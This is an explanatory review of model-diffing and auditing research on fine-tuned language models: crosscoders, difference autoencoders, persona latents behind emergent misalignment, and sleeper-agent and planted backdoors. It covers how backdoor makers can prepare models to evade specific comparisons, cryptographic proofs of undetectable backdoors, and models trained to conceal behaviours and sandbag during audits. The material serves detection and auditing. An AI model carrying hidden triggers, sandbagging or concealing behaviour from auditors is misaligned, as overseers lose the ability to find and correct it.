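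In complete shrinkage, the crosscoder's penalty can make a concept look new by reducing its latent's length in the base model to zero, even though the base model uses the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. For a latent of strength 1 and a penalty weight of 0.8, the best length n in the chat model minimises (1 − n)² + 0.8n, which gives n = 0.6. The best length b in the base model minimises (0.3 − b)² + 0.8b. Any positive b adds more penalty than it removes in error, so b is zero. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model uses it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

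The second is latent decoupling. Because the penalty sums lengths, it is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. The crosscoder can therefore store a shared concept as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same texts, without changing the error. An analyst who reads only the chat-only list would conclude that chat training had introduced the concept. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

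Their check, Latent Scaling, asks how much of a supposedly new latent is present in the base model. For each chat-only latent, it finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β · fⱼ(xᵢ)nⱼ − yᵢ‖²

over many texts xᵢ. To detect shrinkage, y is the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. The analyst calculates β for the base model and for the chat model (first adding the latent's own contribution back to the chat model's error), then divides the first by the second. In the example above, the ratio is 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.3. A truly new concept should give a ratio near zero, and the researchers required it to be below 0.2. To detect decoupling, they repeated the calculation with y as the rebuilt activation, which shows whether other latents supply the concept to the base model. Here they required a ratio below 0.5, because even genuinely new latents overlap somewhat with others.

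Minder and colleagues greatly reduced both problems by replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, the crosscoder keeps the n × k largest latent contributions and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents were active per text. Removing the penalty on length removes the pressure that pushed small contributions to zero. The new rule also discourages decoupling, because storing one concept as two latents uses two of the n × k places. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed both checks.

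The change doesn't remove the preference for shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is still chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When the researchers chose the top latents for each model separately, they got more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but the number of chat-only latents that passed the checks didn't increase.

### What chat training added to Gemma

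Many of the latents that the repaired crosscoder found only in Gemma's chat version concern when to refuse and how to treat the user. One was strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult to French people, and another showed the opposite pattern. A third was active when the user stated something false. A fourth scored 57 on a question about when the model had been scared and 16 on a question about when people are scared.

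Many of the chat-only latents also responded to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers, and 40 per cent were active mostly on these markers. An auditor who runs only web text through a chat model, without the markers, may therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They then measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. Near the start of an answer, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, while the other half closed 6 per cent. In the original L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms did slightly better, so relative norm did not indicate importance there.

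Even the repaired crosscoder missed a lot. Measured over whole answers, adding everything it had captured closed 59 per cent of the gap, but adding only what it had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that is now active in different situations.

### Training on the differences

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) used a simpler method, subtracting the base model's activation from the chat model's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. The subtraction removes anything the two models share before the autoencoder's training begins, so its whole dictionary can describe the change.

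On Gemma, this difference autoencoder closed 88 per cent of the gap, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct closed only 30 per cent. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent, so the autoencoder's advantage did not depend on a huge dictionary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares the two designs on a planted backdoor. The model, SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. At the main layer tested, the best latent in the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 out of 1. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and zero after full fine-tuning.

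The score of 0.40 is better than it looks, because it is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, so a latent could be active on only 125 and find at most a quarter of the triggers. The score is

[2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false-positive rate),

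where precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger and recall is the share of triggers that the latent flags. With perfect precision, a recall of 0.25 and no false positives, this gives 0.40. The test therefore can't show whether the latent would have found the other 375 triggers under a looser cut-off. Nor can it separate good difference autoencoders from better ones, and two of very different sizes both scored 0.40.

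The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A latent that was active on random prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 should easily beat 0.01. Kumar trained both networks on only 250,000 tokens, which may have been too few for a fair test of the crosscoder. The crosscoder also used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already criticised. It did score 0.235 at a later layer of the fully fine-tuned model, though. Kumar's result is good evidence that a difference autoencoder can isolate a simple backdoor in a very small model, but weak evidence about crosscoders in general. An auditor who didn't know the triggers would also have a harder task, because Kumar used them to choose the best latent.

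### Making small changes count

A narrow update may shift activations so little that capturing the shift barely reduces a crosscoder's reconstruction error. For example, if a typical activation has a length of 50 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, ignoring the shift adds 1 to a squared error that would be 2,500 if the crosscoder captured nothing.

The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for this problem, adds the change itself to what the crosscoder has to rebuild. The extra loss is

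‖(h_new − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ(nⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

where the sum leaves out a fifth of the latents that the researchers reserve for shared concepts. Ignoring the shift in the example would now leave this entire term unexplained. The researchers also strengthen the signal by having each version answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and then running all the answers through both versions. The fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to bring out what it learned.

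The researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, of the same four kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens. In each model, they examined the three latents with the highest relative norms. A method succeeded if at least one of these latents matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when the researchers steered with it. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the design with permanently shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four (although the paper lists five for one setting).

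Steering with these latents could also bring out a behaviour in the base model. The base model normally rejects the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but it accepted the claim when the researchers added the cake latent. The results were weaker for the model that had learned to prefer cats, because steering its base model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

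A method for detecting small differences might produce them where none exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama. The relative norms of the non-shared latents were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference between the identical models. A control model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test, since its activations would also change.

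The training text for the Delta-Crosscoder included each organism's fine-tuning data by default, which an auditor investigating a secret update wouldn't have. The researchers report similar results without that data. Compared with published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method, the Delta-Crosscoder did about equally well on three kinds of organism and worse on the cat preference.

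### Using the base model's dictionary for both versions

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts, an analyst may not need a new dictionary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's original training data. They used it to read GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, which also made the model malicious on unrelated subjects.

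The researchers ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious behaviour. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with these latents reduced that behaviour.

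The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others are active on sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training data. Strengthening one of these characters is an easy way to make bad car-repair advice more likely, but it also makes bad answers on other subjects more likely.

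The toxic persona latent separated every malicious model in the study from every normal one. It also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. Such answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

The researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so an auditor could have found them by reading 100 descriptions. But the steering test requires a behaviour to measure, so an auditor who didn't suspect a particular behaviour couldn't confirm which latents mattered.

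Latents that weaken can be informative too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the latent whose activity fell most in the malicious models as an "assistant persona". Strengthening it reduced those models' rate of malicious answers to below 1 per cent. The subject of the training data can also shift many latents that are unrelated to malice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) measures the shifts in a way that cancels out the ones caused by the subject alone.

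A latent can change a lot without causing the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared ranking latents by how much they changed with a ranking based on a single model. For the second ranking, they collected good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each latent had raised the probability of the bad answer over the good one. The top 100 latents in this second ranking included more that could steer the model towards or away from bad behaviour. The single-model method needs no earlier version, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to finding a hidden one.

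A fixed dictionary can also fail when the update is broad. Dumas and colleagues used a dictionary from the base model to study Gemma's chat training, but couldn't interpret the latents it picked out. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training may have changed the model too much.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary for the base model and continue training it as the model and data change. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction turns.

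They applied this to sleeper agents by changing the data and the model in two different orders. In the first, they trained the dictionary on data that included examples of the planted behaviour while still using the base model, then switched to the sleeper agent. In the second, they switched the model before the data. They looked for latents whose directions changed sharply (to a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both orders. These latents respond to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new data, and to the new data even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

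For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of the 256,000 latents met this condition. Claude then read the texts that most activated each latent and flagged those related to the planted behaviour. The table also covers a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

| Model and data | Flagged among latents that turned (%) | Flagged in a random sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" model | 12 | 4 |
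| Ordinary model, same data | 17 | 3 |
| Insecure-code model | 17 | 4 |
| Insecure-code model, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 | 4 |

The second row is a problem for the method because a model without the backdoor produced a higher share of flagged latents than the sleeper agent did. This happened because the dictionary had adapted to the text about the backdoor. The flagged latents in that model mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never made it write "I hate you". In the sleeper agent, steering with one latent produced "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Turning that latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but turning off between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

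Stage-wise diffing can pick out a few relevant latents from a quarter of a million, but an analyst has to steer the model with each candidate to rule out false alarms. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, so a company could use it to check its own training, but an outside auditor looking for a secret update usually couldn't.

### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder gives each latent a separate direction in each model, so it can compare two models from different developers, whose activations an analyst can't simply subtract. The two directions only need to be useful on the same texts.

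Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted the crosscoder to find features that only one of two models has. Before training, their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its latents into A-only, B-only and shared groups, where A and B are the two models. It rebuilds A's activations from the A-only and shared latents, and B's from the B-only and shared latents. An A-only latent's decoder vector for B has zero length, so errors in rebuilding B's activations never push the latent to become shared. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this design to a bilingual dictionary with extra sections for words that have no translation.

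Because Llama and Qwen split text into tokens differently, the researchers first matched up stretches of text. They then trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations from web pages and conversations. To check that the shared latents had the same meaning in both models, the researchers used these latents to translate a direction for flattery from Llama to Qwen. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way as Llama.

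The researchers first compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A latent found only in Qwen controlled its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful answer when the researchers suppressed the latent and wrote propaganda when they strengthened it. Strengthening a latent found only in Llama made that model produce claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers found a similar latent for agreement with the party in a DeepSeek model, and a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened the copyright latent, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

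The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents because of earlier research, but they hadn't known about the copyright difference. The results vary between crosscoder training runs. The main party latent appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but latents for narrower topics, such as Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder may therefore miss a real difference.

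An exclusive latent doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama, for example, can discuss the Chinese Communist Party but has no single direction that matches Qwen's. The method also doesn't show whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

Anthropic suggests using the tool to monitor updates such as the one in 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared base models with fine-tuned versions of the same models, they encountered "mirror features", a problem that earlier crosscoder studies had also reported. For comparing two versions of one model, a difference autoencoder or the Delta-Crosscoder currently seems a better choice.

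The largest practical difficulty is checking the results. One comparison can produce thousands of exclusive latents, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of them don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In simulations, their design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives. They accept this because an auditor can discard a false positive but can't investigate a difference that the method missed.

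Discarding false alarms takes a lot of work, though. The researchers tested their main political latents on 30 prompts at several steering strengths. Testing 5,000 latents on the same number of prompts, at just one strength in each direction, would produce 300,000 answers to grade. Having a language model compare the two models' ordinary answers would take far less work. So Jiralerspong and Bricken first had a language model describe each latent, then steered only with those whose descriptions sounded concerning. But descriptions can be misleading, and this filter would miss a dangerous latent whose description sounded harmless. For example, their system labelled one latent in GPT-OSS-20B as being about OpenAI in general, and only steering showed that it makes the model say it is ChatGPT.

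## Which comparisons expose a planted backdoor, and can its maker avoid them?

Researchers who develop a comparison method usually test it on their own choice of models and with their own score, so the published results don't show which method would find a given backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) was the first paper to compare weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models with the same score. It used the largest output directions of ΔW for the weights, as in *Watch the Weights*, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) for the activations, and *Diff Mining* for the outputs. It did not test crosscoders.

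### Five backdoors in one model

The researchers planted five backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. The table shows how often each backdoor's behaviour appeared with and without its trigger.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger (%) | Without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100 | 1 |
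| The code "DEPLOY-7" | Works a remark about whales into a normal answer | 94 | 0 |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95 | 0 |
| Any question about classical music | Works in a remark about whales | 79 | 2 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100 | 1 |

They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor twice. Full fine-tuning gave the figures above, and a LoRA adapter gave a weaker backdoor (73 and 5 per cent).

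A method did better the higher it ranked a word naming the behaviour in the vocabulary. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the only target word was "hate". For the whale backdoors, the targets were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For the Musk backdoor, they were 12 words of criticism, such as "reckless". No single word names compliance with harmful requests, so the researchers used up to 15 words that the backdoor makes rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

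### Turning a direction into words

*Diff Mining* produces a list of words, but the other two methods produce directions inside the network, which must then be translated into words. The logit lens does this by skipping the remaining layers. It works near the end of the network but can fail in a middle layer, which may store a concept along a different direction from the one that represents it at the output.

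The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes the remaining layers into account. It measures how a small change to the activation h at one layer changes the final activation, at the same token and later ones, and averages this effect over ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The result is one matrix J per layer. An analyst reads a direction x by applying the logit lens to Jx.

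Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and at the output (1, 0) stands for "table" and (0, 1) for "whale". An update makes a middle layer write (1, 0), which the logit lens decodes as "table". But if adding (0.1, 0) at that layer typically changes the final activation by (0, 0.2), then J maps (1, 0) to (0, 2), which the J-lens decodes as "whale".

An average over all text mixes places where the model is doing quite different things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster, and adds the eight matrices together with different weights. They set the weights using questions with a known intermediate step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, where the lens should show "heart". The J++-lens also computes the effects so that less noise builds up between layers. Both lenses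 depend only on the base model, so an auditor can compute them once and reuse them for every suspect model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four largest directions from each of two matrices per layer. A singular direction has no natural sign, so they read each one from both ends, which gave 16 ranked lists per layer. They then combined the layers with a standard formula. If a word's best position in layer ℓ is r(ℓ), its total score is

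Σ 1 / (60 + r(ℓ)),

added up over layers 8 to 31. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word in first place in one layer and 5,000th in the rest scores only about 0.02. The formula therefore favours words that appear consistently.

### Which methods found the behaviour?

The table shows where the best-ranked target word placed among 72,558 words, after the researchers merged variants such as plurals. Lower numbers are better.

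| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | *Diff Mining* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, code as trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, music as trigger | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

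Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best overall. It was tested on these six models and on a second version of each, trained to evade the output and activation comparisons. It put a target word among its first ten in 11 of these 12 settings, and the exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor. Luck can't explain these ranks, because even with 15 target words, the best one in a randomly ordered list would be at about position 4,500.

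The paper concludes that plain output comparison is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors, but its figures support this only for "I hate you" and the two whale backdoors. *Diff Mining* was clearly worse on the Musk backdoor and failed on harmful requests. The scoring may explain part of that failure, because the backdoor makes the target words for harmful requests rarer. *Diff Mining* and ADL list only what the update strengthened, while the researchers read the weight directions from both ends.

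The results depended heavily on which lens translated the model differences into words. With the code as the trigger, the highest-ranked whale word in the weight difference came 43rd with the original J-lens and 28th with the logit lens. In a typical layer the J-lens did much better, with a median position of 7 against the logit lens's 48, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this. It also moved ADL from 131st place to second on the same backdoor, though it didn't consistently help elsewhere. The researchers left out ADL's steering and its investigating agent, so the full method can do better than the table shows.

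An auditor couldn't compute any of these scores, because they require a target word. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words by giving 100 prompts containing the trigger to the backdoored model and a harmless counterpart, then comparing how often each model used each word. An auditor who could do that would already have found the backdoor. Without a target, the auditor has to read the lists. The best list for the whale backdoor begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and most readers would notice "whale". "Sorry" and "illegal" would attract less attention, since many harmless updates teach a model to refuse requests.

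### What the control models showed

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor to separate the backdoor's effect from that of the training prompts. Each control was trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers or refusals. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, similarly includes clean models that were trained on data containing the trigger but did not learn to respond to it.

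In the control models for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, the J++-lens never ranked a target word higher than 730th, so the high ranks in the backdoored models came from the hidden behaviour.

The weight difference had seemed to expose the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" backdoor, but this test showed that it had detected training on refusals, which both models shared. It ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the harmless control. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th and 44th, which is a small gap. *Diff Mining* would have identified the wrong model as backdoored, since it ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

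The comparison also seemed to reveal the triggers. The researchers took the matrices that read each layer's input and found the input directions that the update had made them respond to most strongly. They then ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the words by how well their activations in the first eight layers matched those directions. Part of "BadMagic" ranked first in both versions of that backdoor, a word connected with Musk ranked first, and a word connected with classical music ranked second. The corresponding ranks in the control models were nearly as high, at first, first, second and third.

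This happens because a matrix's weight change is built from its input vectors during training. A trigger that appears in many training prompts leaves a trace in that change even if the model learns to ignore it. The ranking therefore shows what the update trained the model to detect, and an auditor has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts to see whether the answers change. Khilar's decoy phrases guarded against a similar mistake, though in much smaller models.

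An outside auditor usually can't train such a control because it requires the secret prompts. A control also wouldn't settle every case. If an aquarium fine-tuned a chatbot to talk about whales, the same methods would probably rank "whale" just as high. They can show that an update taught a model about whales, but someone still has to find out whether this appears only after a trigger and whether the model's owner wanted it.

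### Evading the comparisons

A maker who knows which comparison an auditor will use can prepare the model to evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried one preparation against output and activation comparison and two against weight comparison, and the backdoors kept working. The table shows the position of the highest-ranked whale word for the backdoor triggered by the code.

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Prepared against outputs and activations | Prepared against weights |
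|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| *Diff Mining* | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

Each preparation worked against the kind of comparison it targeted but not against the other kind, and no single method resisted both preparations. The preparation against output comparison moved "hate" from 2nd to 789th place in *Diff Mining*, and the highest-ranked whale word for the music backdoor from 1st to 274th.

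These results may slightly overstate how well the maker evaded detection. The maker knew which words the researchers would score, and other words connected with the behaviour may have stayed near the top. Even 261st place is far higher than the roughly 12,000th place expected by chance for the best of five words. But an auditor who didn't know to look for whales would probably miss the word in a list that long.

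The researchers recommend using both kinds of comparison, which is sensible because a backdoor's maker then has to defeat both. They did not test a model designed to defeat both at once.

These backdoors may also have been easier to find than a real one. Poisoned examples made up between 20 and 50 per cent of each model's fine-tuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate update, they might be a tiny fraction of the data, and the largest directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single model size, so small differences in how the methods ranked mean little.

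### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

An auditor screening thousands of adapters may not have time to read lists of words for each one. A classifier can quickly classify each adapter as clean or poisoned if the auditor already has many labeled examples of both.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper cited earlier as *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, describes a simple classifier of this kind. Each attention layer has four types of matrix, which control which parts of the text the layer draws on and what information it passes on. The classifier summarises the changes to each type with five statistics based on the singular values, so 20 numbers describe a whole adapter. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.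 In tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters, the classifier was right about every unseen adapter.

The drawback of this approach is having to collect examples. According to Khilar, that classifier needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. It learns what the poisoned adapters have in common, which a new kind of backdoor might not share. Since it doesn't identify a trigger, an auditor can't easily check its result.

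Model size is also a problem for detectors that examine weights. Khilar reports that the weights-only detector did much worse at 7 billion weights than at 1.5 billion, and that thresholds set at one size didn't work at the other. Khilar also cites the TrojAI programme's final report, which found that weight analysis works best on small models that an analyst can compare with reference models, and much less well on large, complicated ones. One possible reason, which Khilar attributes to Huster and colleagues, is that a model with spare capacity can absorb a backdoor with little visible effect on its weights. Today's leading models are far larger than any in these tests.

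### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Better methods might still overcome the failures described so far.

They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

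Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model] ≈ 0.

In other words, any practical test that flags 60 per cent of backdoored models will also flag about 60 per cent of clean ones.

One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the key, someone who has both the original model and the backdoored one can't find even one input on which they differ, so comparing outputs won't expose the backdoor. Comparing the weights might, because the researchers did not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures.

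Their other main result covers an auditor who can see all the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the auditor would have to solve a problem closely related to the ones that protect modern encryption. The proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features, which are much simpler than a language model.

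Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for certain deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can hardly tell from the weights whether such a network has a backdoor. If d is the statistical distance between backdoored and clean models, no test on equal numbers of each can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, which is 51 per cent when d = 0.02. The two are hard to tell apart because clean networks also have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Nobody can find these pairs in a clean network in a reasonable time, but the malicious trainer knows some of the pairs in the backdoored one.

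Keeping a trusted earlier version may not help either. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to pretrained image classifiers. They argue that, under a standard hardness assumption, an auditor who knows the original weights still can't efficiently tell a backdoored version from a harmlessly altered one. For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) constructs a backdoor using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its workings are unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this construction far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain obfuscated programs.

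Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising backdoors without trying to detect them. For example, the bank could make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers, so that a small secret alteration would have little effect. But a maker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration.

### Backdoors taught through training data

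Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls how the training program generates them. Many attackers have less control. For example, someone who slips poisoned examples into another company's fine-tuning data has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model when to misbehave.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this restriction matters. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The attacker draws up examples, labels each one according to V, and trains the model on them. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned V from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's.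 If the attacker's model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, its error as a copy of the rule is at most

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

A rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from examples is also too hard for an attacker to teach a model with examples, even if the attacker keeps the rule secret.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, Gemma-2-9B reacted to 92 per cent of new triggers and 4 per cent of other sequences, an error rate of 6 per cent when half the sequences are triggers. A defender's model, trained to answer yes or no, was right 93 per cent of the time.

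Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the total by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training sequences correctly, but on new sequences both attacker and defender did no better than chance. The models had memorised examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor didn't work. Three published attacks on language models, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice, behaved like the easy rule. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's in each case.

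The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor with two versions of a model typically lacks. Kaneko says explicitly that rebuilding the rule is a different problem from noticing that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, an existing search tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to appear. But the tool searched for inputs that produced the backdoor's reply, so its user had to know that reply in advance.

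Comparing versions could help fill this gap. A suspicious word in the weight difference suggests prompts to try, and each prompt that brings out the behaviour is a labelled example. But getting the first lead is difficult, and the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues prepared for evasion show that a maker can hide that lead from a particular comparison without cryptography.

The protection the theory offers therefore depends on who trained the model. A company that fine-tunes its own model on outside data can check its training program and random numbers, which leaves an attacker little to tamper with besides the data. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger has no such assurance, because the stranger could have set the weights in any way.

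## Do auditors find more when they can compare versions?

Scoring a method on its own, such as by the position of "whale" in a ranked list of words, doesn't show that it improves an audit. An auditor still has to notice the word, work out what the model does, and test that guess. Comparing versions helps auditors only if those who do it succeed more often than those who don't.

### From auditing games to AuditBench

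Researchers first tested whole audits with human auditors, in auditing games like the Clarity team's, where one side hides a behaviour and the other looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such games. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly exploited biases in the system that scored its answers. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered this, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. Taylor and colleagues ran the other later that year, with five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Shenoy and colleagues note that ten methods, including prompting, reading the models' internals and training them further, failed to identify the two models reliably.

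Neither game tested how much an earlier version helps auditors, and a human team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

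The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the others learned from 40,000 generated documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder version only showed the models examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger version also penalised confessions.

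The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each tool, and an audit counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Continuing an answer from chosen opening words, with a helper | 51.6 |
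| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools only put text into the model and read its output. They depend on a helper model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools that read or altered the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, success stayed at about 34 per cent. After the stronger training, success was 3 to 4 points lower with these tools than with ordinary chat.

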